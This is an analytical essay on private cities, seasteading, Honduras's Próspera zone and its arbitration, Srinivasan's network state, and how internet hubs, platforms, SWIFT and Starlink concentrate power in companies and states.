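Founders of new countries had already tried artificial islands. In 1968 an Italian engineer declared independence on a platform off Rimini, which he called Rose Island, and Italy's navy blew it up the next year. In 1972 a Nevada businessman had sand dumped on a reef in the South Pacific to create the Republic of Minerva, and Tonga annexed it within months. Grimmelmann concludes in *Sealand and HavenCo Part V*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that nations have shown they do not want new competitors of this kind.

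The law of the sea leaves very little room for such projects. Under the UN convention of 1982, a coastal state has jurisdiction over artificial islands up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. Beyond that limit nobody may claim sovereignty, and a floating platform does not count as an island with waters of its own. Ships must sail under a country's flag, and any country's warships may board a ship without one.

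Patri Friedman and Wayne Gramlich, a software engineer, founded the Seasteading Institute in California in 2008, with $500,000 from Peter Thiel. They wanted floating towns that would try out new forms of government and that people could join or leave by moving their homes. Structures that could survive the open ocean turned out to be very expensive, so the institute began to look for sheltered water near a coast, where it would need permission from the state that controlled the water.

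In January 2017 the government of French Polynesia signed a memorandum with the institute, agreeing to consider a special legal framework for a floating settlement if studies showed that the project would benefit the territory without harming the environment. A company called Blue Frontiers hoped to finish about a dozen buildings by 2020, at a cost of about $60 million. Many islanders saw the project as a tax refuge for rich foreigners in their lagoon. As the 2018 elections approached, the government said that the memorandum had never been binding and had expired at the end of 2017, and nothing was built.

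Early in 2019 Chad Elwartowski, an American bitcoin trader, and his partner moved to sea without asking permission. They lived in a small cabin on top of a floating steel column, a little over 12 nautical miles from the Thai island of Phuket. This put them just outside Thailand's territorial waters but well inside its 200-mile exclusive economic zone. In April the Thai authorities accused them of threatening the country's independence, a charge that can carry the death penalty. The couple fled before the navy arrived and towed the cabin ashore. The reaction was disproportionate to two people in a cabin, though Thailand did have a legal claim to control the structure.

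Elwartowski's next attempt was a cruise ship. In October 2020 he and two partners, in a company called Ocean Builders, bought the *Pacific Dawn* for about $9.5 million and renamed it *Satoshi*, after Bitcoin's inventor. They planned to moor it off Panama as a home for people who worked in cryptocurrency, and began auctioning its 777 cabins. But they could not open without insurance, and they could not find an insurer. The ship would also have had to sail out regularly to discharge its treated sewage. They cancelled the plan within about two months, before any paying resident had moved in and without any government having to stop them. A British cruise line ended up with the ship.

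Ocean Builders has since focused on floating houses in Panama's coastal waters, where Panamanian law applies. More than eighteen years after the institute's founding, no community lives permanently on the high seas outside any state's control.

### A private city in Honduras

People who wanted to contract with a state found Honduras more willing. The American economist Paul Romer had proposed charter cities, new towns on empty land with their own rules, ideally guaranteed by a trusted foreign government. Honduras passed a law for such zones in 2011, but no foreign guarantor came forward, and Romer left the project in 2012 after the government signed an investor deal he had not seen. The Supreme Court struck down the law that October, and in December Congress dismissed four of the judges who had voted against it.

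Congress then changed the constitution and in 2013 passed a new law creating Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs). A zone could have its own courts, taxes, police and commercial law, but Honduran criminal law still applied. The reshaped Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2014.

Próspera, the best-known zone, is on the Caribbean island of Roatán. Its founder, the Venezuelan-born financier Erick Brimen, created Honduras Próspera Inc., which won approval for the zone in December 2017. Businesses there could follow the regulations of any of several dozen countries or propose their own. By 2024 the company had raised about $120 million, partly from funds backed by Thiel and the investors Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen. It built an apartment tower and attracted firms that wanted to sell experimental gene therapies to foreign customers.

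Residents of Próspera sign a contract with the zone, as customers do. They can also vote, but the company appoints four of the nine members of the governing council, and major decisions need six votes, so the company can block them. In Hirschman's terms, residents have a good deal of exit but little voice. Other Hondurans could vote only in national elections, and in November 2021 they elected Xiomara Castro, a left-wing candidate who had promised to abolish the zones.

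In April 2022 Congress repealed the zone law and voted to remove the zones from the constitution, but the constitutional change needed a second vote, which never took place. On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the framework had been unconstitutional from the start.

### The dispute over compensation

The company's strongest protection came from other states, through a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic that lets American investors take a government to arbitration. *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) records that the company filed its case with ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, on 20 December 2022. The company claimed $10.775 billion, about a third of Honduras's annual economic output.

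Honduras objected that the company should have gone to Honduran courts first. No state had won on this argument up to 2022, according to a standard commentary cited in the tribunal's decision, and Honduras did not win on it either. Ambrose, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Honduras Denounces The ICSID Convention*, count ten pending cases against Honduras, nine of them begun since Castro came to power. The government gave notice in February 2024 that it was leaving the ICSID Convention, and the withdrawal took effect that August (ICSID, 2024). The Próspera case continued because the company had filed it before Honduras left.

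Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial*, filed in October 2025, sets out the company's full case. The company argues that it relied on Honduras's invitation to foreign investors, its 50-year guarantee of the zones' legal framework, and a separate agreement with the company in March 2021 that confirmed the guarantee. It says the zones left Honduran sovereignty intact because the state had designed and approved them. It also argues that it is entitled to the 50 years of legal stability that Honduras promised Kuwaiti investors in another treaty, because the trade agreement entitles Americans to treatment as good as any other foreigner gets. Finally, it says that Castro's government "stacked" the Supreme Court before the 2024 ruling.

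That last complaint is weaker than it looks. The parties divided the court's fifteen seats when Congress chose the judges in February 2023, and Castro's party got only six. The same complaint applies to the 2014 ruling that is the company's best precedent, because Congress had removed judges who opposed the zones shortly before it.

Opponents object partly on democratic grounds. People who were children when Congress gave a 50-year guarantee cannot vote to change it, even as adults. Residents of Crawfish Rock, a village next to Próspera, also feared for their land, because the zone law let the state expropriate property for a zone. The company promised never to accept expropriated land, but the villagers had to trust it to keep its word. Campaigners argue in the Institute for Policy Studies' *Honduran and international allies issue statement denouncing Honduras' return to ICSID* (2026) that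 the arbitration system threatens national sovereignty, collective rights and the state's freedom to act in the public interest.

The arbitrators will decide whether Honduras broke promises that bind it under the treaty and the 2021 agreement, and what that cost the company. They do not have to decide whether private cities are a good idea. The company's case on the first question looks strong, because the state did sign. But the company also knew the risk it was taking, since it amended the stability agreement on 18 November 2021, ten days before an election in which a leading candidate was promising to repeal the law.

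The October 2025 filing asks Honduras either to restore the company's rights or to pay $1.63 billion, about 15 per cent of the original claim. Mealey's' *Island City Investors Want Honduras To 'See Reason' Or Pay $1.63 Billion* (2026) reports that the investors said they would much prefer "a constructive dialogue". Some critics still use the original figure. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (April 2026) describes the dispute as worth $10.8 billion.

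Even the smaller sum is more than thirteen times the $120 million the company had raised by 2024. The gap arises because the company's experts used projected income to estimate what its business would be worth today if Honduras had kept its word, then subtracted what it is actually worth. Most of the claim is therefore for the future profits of a city that does not yet exist, and the amount depends heavily on how believable the company's business plan is.

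### Where Próspera stands in late 2026

Nasry Asfura, whose conservative National Party had created the zones, became president in January 2026. He signed the arbitration convention again on 6 March, according to ICSID (2026), and it came back into force for Honduras on 16 August. The World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, praised this as a signal that Honduras was open for business. IISD saw a poor and indebted country under pressure to look friendly to investors, and exposing itself to more large claims as a result.

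Asfura's government is still fighting the Próspera case. In January Honduras asked the tribunal to rule on whether it had jurisdiction before hearing the merits, which could have ended the case early. The tribunal refused in March. According to Mealey's *Honduras' Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026), the tribunal found the objections too closely tied to the merits to decide separately.

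The zone has kept operating, although under the Supreme Court's interpretation it has no legal existence. The company conceded in its filing that the Castro government never forced it to close. In September 2026 Próspera swore in its own "civil prosecutor". The attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, had been considering talks with the company, according to Lopez (2026), in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*, but he objected that the appointment had no basis in Honduran law. Days later his office filed a criminal complaint accusing the new prosecutor and another man of treason and usurping public functions, as Quintero (2026) reported on 21 September in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera por traición*. It is up to the public prosecutors whether to bring charges.

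Próspera responded the next day by proposing a round table with the attorney general's office and other institutions (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026). Honduras's National Anti-Corruption Council had called for talks a few days earlier, on condition that they follow the Supreme Court's ruling (Ortega, *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para resolver situación de las Zede*, 2026). Aspra told reporters that the arbitrators would travel to Roatán and the mainland port of La Ceiba in October to inspect the investments. The arbitrators have yet to decide the main questions.

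A victory for the company would be worth a lot of money to its investors, but it would not make Próspera sovereign. The tribunal exists because states signed a convention, and national courts would have to enforce its award against Honduran property abroad. Honduras could also pay the award and keep the zones closed.

### The network state

Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, thought that earlier founders had started at the wrong end by looking for land. In a 2013 talk, which drew on Hirschman, he urged technologists to build "an opt-in society" outside the United States. His 2022 book *The Network State* describes how to do it, in seven stages:

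1. Found a "startup society", an online community with a shared moral purpose, such as living without sugar.
2. Organise its members so that they can act together, for example to bargain with companies.
3. Build trust through meetings in person, and an internal economy that runs on cryptocurrency.
4. Raise money from members to buy flats, houses and eventually whole towns.
5. Connect these scattered places online, so that members can move between them with a digital passport.
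6. Publish a running census of members, income and land on a blockchain, so that outsiders can check the community's size.
7. Win diplomatic recognition from one existing government, and then from others.

A group can complete the first six stages under ordinary contract and property law. Many churches and companies have more members, income and land than a small country, but they have not become states. Buying a building does not give the buyer the right to make law inside it. The plan therefore depends on the seventh stage, which existing governments control.

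Srinivasan argues that governments will recognise a network state if it is large enough. Many members of the United Nations have fewer than a million people, so a community of several million would be too large to ignore, and small governments already strike deals with companies. But governments do not base recognition on size. Few recognise Taiwan, which has 23 million people. Somaliland has governed itself since 1991, but no UN member recognised it until Israel did in December 2025. Both territories are claimed by other states, which most governments do not want to offend. A network state would face the same objection from every country in which it owned land.

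### Network School, from Malaysia to Kazakhstan

Srinivasan began testing the early stages in 2024 with Network School, which took over a hotel in Forest City, a largely empty $100 billion Chinese development in the Malaysian state of Johor. CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty* (2026), summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, gives the first intake as 128 people and later numbers as several hundred at a time. Participants paid about $1,500 a month for a room, meals, a gym and technology workshops, which was less than similar schemes in Silicon Valley charged. The turnout suggests some demand for living among like-minded technologists, but it is weaker evidence of demand for a new country.

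*Booted from Malaysia, tech guru Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron* (Ang, 2026) reports that the trouble began with a video on social media. Users claimed that Israelis were attending the school on second passports. Malaysia does not recognise Israel and generally bars Israeli passport holders. Immigration officials investigated and found no misuse of travel documents. On 21 July 2026 the city council revoked the school's business licence anyway, saying it had broken its licence conditions and the rules on using its premises. The council also ordered the school to stop all activities from the next day, and Johor's government supported the decision.

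The stated reasons may have been genuine, but the timing suggests that the row over Israelis mattered more. Either way, a local council forced the community to leave by withdrawing a permit of the kind a restaurant needs, and Malaysia did not need to send its army or prove a crime. One participant with American and Israeli citizenship was also ordered to leave the country. The US State Department then summoned Malaysia's ambassador to explain, so the participant's protection came from an ordinary state.

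The day after the school lost its licence, Srinivasan signed a memorandum with the authorities in Kazakhstan. He promised a new campus there with faster visas, simpler rules for companies that want to move their registration and an active effort to recruit talent. Exit worked in Tiebout's limited sense, because the school could leave a government that did not want it for one that did. But a memorandum is usually a statement of intentions, as the seasteaders learned in French Polynesia. And Kazakhstan offered services such as visas and company registration, which only a state can provide.

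### What Shenzhen and Dubai owe their governments

Supporters of private cities reasonably respond to these failures by pointing out that special zones often succeed. Shenzhen was a county of a few hundred thousand people when China made part of it a special zone in 1980, and it now has about 18 million. Dubai built a financial centre with its own courts, which judge cases in English under rules modelled on English law. The UN's trade and development agency counted nearly 5,400 special zones in 147 economies in 2019. Supporters argue that if a territory can do so well under different rules, Próspera deserved the same chance.

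A 2017 World Bank study used satellite images of lights at night to measure growth in 346 zones in 22 countries, and found that most had done no better than the countries around them. Shenzhen and Dubai are famous successes but not typical. They support the claim that different rules in a small area can attract people and money, but not the further claim that such places escape the state, because states granted their rules and could withdraw them.

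The Chinese government granted Shenzhen its privileges and withdrew some once they had served their purpose. It chose the site next to Hong Kong, approved the zone's regulations and appointed its leaders through the Communist Party. Companies in the zone used to pay 15 per cent tax on their profits, less than half the standard rate elsewhere in China. A national law that took effect in 2008 raised the rate in stages, and by 2012 most of them paid the ordinary 25 per cent. Shenzhen had no tribunal where it could challenge the change, and the city kept growing.

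The United Arab Emirates amended its constitution in 2004 so that financial zones, such as Dubai's, could have their own commercial law, though federal criminal law still applies inside them. In September 2021 the ruler of Dubai abolished the financial centre's arbitration body by decree, without public warning, and transferred its work to another institution. Lawyers around the world had named the old body in contracts and had to work out what those clauses now meant. Foreign firms stayed, since the ruler has a strong interest in keeping their business and usually succeeds.

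Investors in China and Dubai rely on the host government's self-interest, and neither place holds elections that could bring the government's opponents to power. In Honduras, voters elected the government's opponents. Some admirers of private cities might conclude that zones need protection from voters, which is roughly what the 50-year guarantee was meant to provide.

Zones can survive in democracies, however. Ireland opened a free zone at Shannon airport in 1959, and it has lasted through more than twenty changes of government. Shannon offered low taxes and relief from customs duties, but never had its own courts, council or prosecutor. When the European Commission objected to its special 10 per cent tax rate, Ireland phased the rate out and gave companies across the country a rate of 12.5 per cent.

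## Network hubs and large platforms as holders of power

Unlike a special zone, whose host government can take back its privileges, the internet has no single host. Its designers let any computer join and let data travel by whatever route was open, and Barlow and others concluded that nobody could hold power over such a network. The design stayed open, but most people came to use the internet through a few large companies. This gave power to those companies and to the governments that can give them orders.

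### How an open network grows hubs

The standards for email are public, and anyone can run a mail server. But whoever runs one has to filter spam, install security updates and persuade Google and Microsoft that mail from an unknown server is genuine. Most people let a large company do this work, usually for free. Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the encrypted messaging app Signal, wrote in 2022 that people do not want to run their own servers and never will.

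Services also get cheaper to run per customer and more useful as they grow. A company with millions of customers can spread the cost of its engineers and buildings over all of them, and a social network is worth joining mainly if one's friends are already there. Someone who wants to leave Facebook for a better rival has to persuade those friends to leave at the same time.

In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert showed how quickly this produces inequality. In the simplest version of their model, sites join a network one at a time. Each newcomer links to one existing site, and a site with twice as many links is twice as likely to be chosen. Once t sites have joined, the site that arrived in position i has on average about

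√(t/i) links

In a model where new sites tend to link to sites that already have many links, the hundredth site in a network of a million can expect about 100 links, while the latest has one. If new sites linked at random, the hundredth would have about ten. The model exaggerates the advantage of arriving early (Google was a latecomer to search), but it explains why hubs appear even when nobody plans them.

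Hubs also weaken Gilmore's claim that the internet routes around censorship, because a government can target them, whereas accidental damage is mostly random. Albert, Barabási and Hawoong Jeong found in 2000 that removing 5 per cent of the sites at random from a network with hubs hardly lengthened the paths between the rest, but removing the best-connected 5 per cent doubled their length.

The physical internet has hubs as well. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) noted in *Weaponised interdependence* that 97 per cent of intercontinental traffic runs through about 300 cables. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of these cables near Egypt and disrupted much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. *Few Throats to Choke* (2018), a study of the routes data take, found that a few large networks dominate them. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia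 disrupted banks and government websites in several countries. It also took down Signal, which encrypts messages so that Amazon can't read them but rents Amazon's computers to carry them.

### Watching and cutting off

Farrell and Newman argued that hubs give power to any state with authority over them. The state can order a hub to hand over information about its users, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. It can also order the hub to shut some users out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, a state needs jurisdiction over the hub, as well as laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders.

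Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that one New York bank, now Citibank, was developing. They chose Belgium to avoid taking sides between New York and London. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used SWIFT, and it had become a hub itself.

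In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data, and SWIFT found it hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. European politicians protested, but according to Farrell and Newman the dominant parties quietly accepted it as long as the Americans shared what they found.

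In March 2012, after a US Senate committee backed sanctions on SWIFT itself, the EU banned SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on the EU's blacklist. This was the first time the United States and the EU had used SWIFT to cut off a country's main banks. Iran's oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013. A European oil embargo and American penalties on buyers took effect at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the SWIFT ban caused, but Iran made reconnection a priority in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement.

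In 2018 the United States left that agreement and threatened SWIFT again. Farrell and Newman's theory implies that America and Europe can use SWIFT as a chokepoint only when they agree, and this time the EU objected. SWIFT suspended the Iranian banks anyway. Britain, France and Germany set up a company to maintain some trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023. Hosting the hub gave Europe less power than the theory implies, because SWIFT's member banks needed access to dollars.

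Russia coped with disconnection much better than Iran did. In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the EU disconnected seven Russian banks from SWIFT. It initially spared Sberbank and Gazprombank, through which Europeans paid for gas. Russia's economy shrank by less than 2 per cent that year and grew by about 4 per cent the next, although one legal scholar had compared disconnection to "crossing the nuclear threshold". Russia kept selling oil to China and India, and its central bank had been building a substitute for SWIFT since 2014, when Western governments first discussed cutting Russia off. The freezing of roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves probably hurt it more than disconnection did.

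*Hosting is not capturing* (2026) observes that states that control a chokepoint resist others' attempts to find alternatives, because their leverage depends on having no competitors. The response to Russia's system fits this pattern. In June 2024 the EU barred its banks outside Russia from using the system, and that November the US Treasury warned foreign banks that they could face sanctions for joining.

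### What Snowden disclosed

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents that described how the agency collected internet data. The NSA used several methods:

- **PRISM.** The agency required companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook to hand over the messages of particular foreigners.
- **Upstream collection.** Telecommunications companies, above all AT&T, copied traffic for the agency from the cables and junctions that carry data through the United States.
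- **Taps abroad.** With its British counterpart, the agency copied data moving between Google's own data centres without the company's knowledge.

A Brazilian writing to a German could come within the NSA's reach simply because both used Gmail. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, called this "a home game for us". Google responded to the NSA's taps on the links between its data centres by encrypting those links. This made the taps much less useful but did not affect PRISM, the programme through which the NSA obtains data from American companies, because Google holds the keys to ordinary Gmail messages and has to obey American orders.

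The United States did not generally use its internet companies to cut other countries off. Farrell and Newman wrote that this was because American governments thought open networks served the country's interests, and because no law let them order a company such as Facebook to exclude a foreign state.

Their theory explains why so few governments have this kind of power. Most hubs are in rich countries, above all the United States, because American companies led the industry when the networks were growing. The EU has some hubs and strong regulators, and China has built its own platforms. Almost any state can filter or shut down the internet at home, as *This internet, on the ground* (2021) points out, but only a few can use it to reach people abroad. In Krasner's terms, the internet weakened many governments' control over what crosses their own borders and gave a few governments more control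 over what crosses other countries' borders.

### Platforms that set rules on speech

Strange argued in 1996 that firms were acquiring authority that governments used to hold, and control over online speech is a good example. Facebook's staff decide what its more than three billion users may post. In January 2021 Twitter, Facebook and YouTube suspended Donald Trump's accounts while he was still president. Angela Merkel's spokesman said that lawmakers, not company managers, should set limits on free speech.

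The companies won that dispute at first, and in 2022 a judge dismissed Trump's lawsuit against Twitter. After he won the 2024 election, Meta, which owns Facebook, settled for $25 million in January 2025, X (formerly Twitter) for about $10 million in February, and YouTube for $24.5 million in September. American courts had given the companies strong legal protection, so they probably settled because a president can hurt or help them in many other ways.

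Elsewhere the result has depended on what a government can seize and on whether Washington intervenes. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X in August 2024 after the company refused to suspend certain accounts and had no legal representative in the country. The court also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, another of Elon Musk's businesses, to collect X's fines. X complied within six weeks. Canada had less success with a 2023 law requiring large platforms to pay news publishers. Meta responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and was still blocking it two years later. In June 2025 Canada also cancelled a tax on large digital companies, the day before the first payments were due, because Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

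A dispute between X and European regulators has grown into one between the EU and the United States. In December 2025 the EU fined X €120 million for breaches of its Digital Services Act, which included misleading users with its blue "verified" ticks. Later that month the United States barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who had championed the law. X is contesting the fine in court.

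### App stores and cloud services

Apple and Google decide which apps most phones can easily install, so a government that wants to ban an app can go to them instead of to the app's users.

| When | Government | App | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Russia | A tactical voting guide from Alexei Navalny's opposition movement | Apple and Google removed it as voting began, after Russia threatened to prosecute their local staff |
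| April 2024 | China | WhatsApp and Threads | Apple removed them from its Chinese store |
| January 2025 | United States | TikTok, under a law that required its Chinese owner to sell | Both stores removed it, then restored it in February after the attorney general promised not to penalise them |
| October 2025 | United States | ICEBlock, which let people report sightings of immigration officers | Apple removed it at the attorney general's request |

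The stores complied every time, in a democracy as well as under authoritarian governments. The EU has also made Apple change its own rules. It required Apple to allow rival app stores on European iPhones in 2024, and in April 2025 the European Commission fined it €500 million for stopping developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Apple changed its terms that June but appealed the fine. The company still has some bargaining power, and has delayed several new features in Europe, blaming EU rules.

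Cloud companies rent out computers and software over the internet, and losing access can stop an organisation from working. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Employees lost their email, although Indian law did not recognise the sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft soon restored the service. The EU's decision briefly took effect in India because an American company carried it out.

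The United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025, and he lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. That autumn, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

Microsoft has also denied services to a state on its own initiative. In September 2025 it cut off some services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The decision stood, but its effect was limited because the unit had reportedly already moved the recordings elsewhere, and other parts of the Israeli military remained customers.

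### Starlink in Ukraine and Iran

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is the hardest case for the view that states always prevail over companies. Ukraine's army has relied on it since Russia invaded in 2022 and disabled other communication links. Reuters later reported that in September 2022 Musk ordered staff to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Nobody disputes that Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage for an attack on Russia's fleet in Crimea.

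The problem returned on a larger scale from 13 to 24 October 2026, when restrictions on Starlink and its military version, Starshield, disrupted Ukrainian forces, including the interceptor drones that defend cities. Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks in that period, according to a letter from two senators to Musk (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2026).

Reports conflict on who ordered the restrictions on Starlink in Ukraine, and both accounts rely on anonymous sources. Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the order came from the White House, though one official said it did not come from the president. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributes the decision to Musk. Public statements also conflict. Musk said that the government owns Starshield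 and that the military and the president decide its limits. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested that SpaceX could impose restrictions under its own terms of service, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that access decisions rested with the company.

Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine. Meduza's *Pentagon watchdog declines to investigate Starlink outages in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the office declined and referred them to the Air Force and Space Force, and ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026) adds that it considered the issue contractual. On 12 November Ukraine reported new disruption, saying that terminals moving faster than 161 kilometres an hour were losing service, which makes it hard to chase fast drones. SpaceX said it had changed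 nothing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Senators Urge SpaceX to Preserve Records on Ukraine Starshield Limits* (2026).

If the White House gave the order, this is the chokepoint effect, which Farrell and Newman thought American law did not let Washington use through internet companies. If Musk did, a private citizen restricted an army during a war. The first explanation fits a longer pattern. *US has for years asked Musk to alter Starlink service in Ukraine* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, cites six former officials who describe repeated requests from the Biden and Trump administrations. The administrations asked SpaceX to switch the service off for Iranian-backed militias in Yemen and Lebanon, and on in Ukraine and inside Iran. Washington had apparently found that it could make requests of the company where it had no power to give orders. Either way, Ukraine did not make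 the decision and could not reverse it.

Iran has also lost a dispute over Starlink, though less completely. It bans the service, and the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies backed its complaint that SpaceX was operating there illegally. Smuggled terminals kept working, because SpaceX has no staff or bank accounts in Iran and the American government wanted the service there. Iran has resorted to jamming signals and arresting terminal owners. Barlow would have recognised a network that a hostile government cannot switch off, but this one works because another government supports it.

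### Where the power went

Guéhenno predicted that power in a network would depend on how many people one is in contact with, which fits hubs well, but he expected such a network to have no centre. Mathews expected cheap communication to favour networks over hierarchies, whereas Google and Amazon are hierarchies that run networks. Individuals gained a good deal, including the ability to publish worldwide for almost nothing, but they did so as customers of companies that can close their accounts.

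Musk comes closest to the sovereign individual of Davidson and Rees-Mogg. He can bargain with governments, and even the United States would find him hard to replace. In June 2025, during a public quarrel, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk said that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, then withdrew the threat within hours. Neither could easily do without the other. But Musk's power comes from owning a large company that depends on American licences, contracts and launch sites, not from encryption or from leaving a state. Very few people could gain power in this way.

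### Europe's search for alternatives

The restrictions on Ukraine alarmed European officials partly because Europe has the same dependence. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70 per cent of the European cloud market. In June 2025 a senior lawyer at Microsoft's French subsidiary told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's consent. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets investigators demand data that American companies store abroad.

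European governments call their response "digital sovereignty". The EU's research centre defines this as the capacity to act independently in digital matters while staying connected to global networks, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Defined this way, the term means something closer to state capacity than to sovereignty in the usual sense. Nobody disputes the EU's right to make law on cloud computing, but it lacks companies that could replace the American ones.

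The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, as part of a package meant to reduce reliance on American and Asian companies (ABC News, *European Union launches tech sovereignty initiative to boost chips, cloud and AI*, 2026). The act would sort cloud services into four levels of sovereignty. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) argues that the US CLOUD Act makes it legally impossible for American firms to meet the standards for sensitive government work. Later that month, the Commission also tightened its rules on American cloud providers (Euronews, *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers in tech sovereignty push*, 2026). In November, members of the European Parliament were still pressing to reduce reliance on foreign companies (Euronews, *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure*,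 2026).

Critics, most of them outside the EU, call the proposal discriminatory. It does discriminate in effect, though the CLOUD Act gives Europe a reason to treat American firms differently. In practice, rules on government purchases can guarantee European providers some customers but cannot quickly give them the scale that made American services cheap. European providers also rely on American chips.

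States also depend on companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, though it relies on foreign suppliers itself. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that a chokepoint's strength depends on how long users would need to switch to an alternative and how much they have stockpiled, and that using a chokepoint encourages others to build substitutes. By that measure, Starlink's position is secure for some years. It has about 10,000 satellites in orbit, while the EU's planned constellation, IRIS², will have about 290 and is unlikely to offer full service before 2030.

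## Earlier forecasts that computers would strengthen central control

From the late 1940s to the 1970s, novelists, lawyers, management scholars and Soviet engineers forecast that computers would strengthen whoever was already at the centre. The power of Google, Amazon and Starlink might seem to confirm these forecasts. The failure of May's or Barlow's predictions does not make the older forecasts right, and they have to pass the same four tests, except that the third is now whether the central authority gained the power that the forecaster named.

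### Orwell's telescreens

George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) appeared four years after his essay on cheap and expensive weapons, and hardly mentions computing machines. The Party relies on the telescreen, a television that also watches and listens, and nobody can tell when the police are looking. According to a banned book inside the novel, this invention ended private life. But the Party mostly watches its own members, and few of the "proles", who make up 85 per cent of the population, have a telescreen at home.

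Orwell wrote in June 1949 that the society in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* would not necessarily arrive, but that something like it could. The novel was therefore a warning, and its date was part of the story. In 1984 itself, East Germany probably came closest to that society, and its secret police relied on people and paper. By 1989 the secret police had about 91,000 staff and at least 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million people.

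The equipment came later, when people bought the phones with cameras and microphones that most adults now carry. The Chinese region of Xinjiang is the closest match to the novel. In 2019 Human Rights Watch took apart an app that police there used and found that it flagged people for investigation for reasons such as using too much electricity. The system still needed officials to visit homes and guards to run the camps. Democracies where people carry the same phones have not become one-party states.

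### The American data bank

In April 1965 a committee under the Yale economist Richard Ruggles proposed a national data centre for researchers. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus 2013) reports that twenty American statistical agencies held more than 600 large data sets on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and that scholars often could not find out what existed. The centre would have stored the tapes and made them compatible.

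Supporters of the centre told Congress about its public benefits but could not explain how it would differ from one that kept files on individuals. Cornelius Gallagher, who chaired the House hearings in July 1966, accepted that nobody intended this, but he worried about what the centre might become as officials added more information over the years. A *New York Times* editorial warned of an "Orwellian nightmare". In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the centre until engineers had worked out how to protect privacy, and the government never built it.

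Alan Westin, a law professor at Columbia, developed a theory behind these worries in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967). He defined privacy as people's claim to decide when, how and how far others learn about them, which is close to the definition Hughes used in 1993. Westin warned that once payments and records moved onto computers, organisations could reconstruct a person's life from their transactions. He and Michael Baker later checked what computers had changed by visiting 55 organisations for the National Academy of Sciences. They reported in 1972 that computers had mostly taken over existing paper files and had not yet brought the new powers of surveillance that critics feared.

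Westin's warning later came true, partly because Congress had blocked only the plan to put records in one place. Edgar Dunn, a consultant who reviewed the proposal for the government in 1965, had pointed out that the value lay in matching records with one another. The Privacy Act of 1974 limited how agencies could share records, but it had many exceptions, and matching became cheaper every year. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified data across the government. That June the Supreme Court let his Department of Government Efficiency see Social Security records while a lawsuit over that access continued.

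The hearings of the 1960s treated the state as the main threat, according to Flow's *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022). Few people expected that private companies would collect most of the data and that governments would then buy or demand it, as in the programmes Snowden disclosed.

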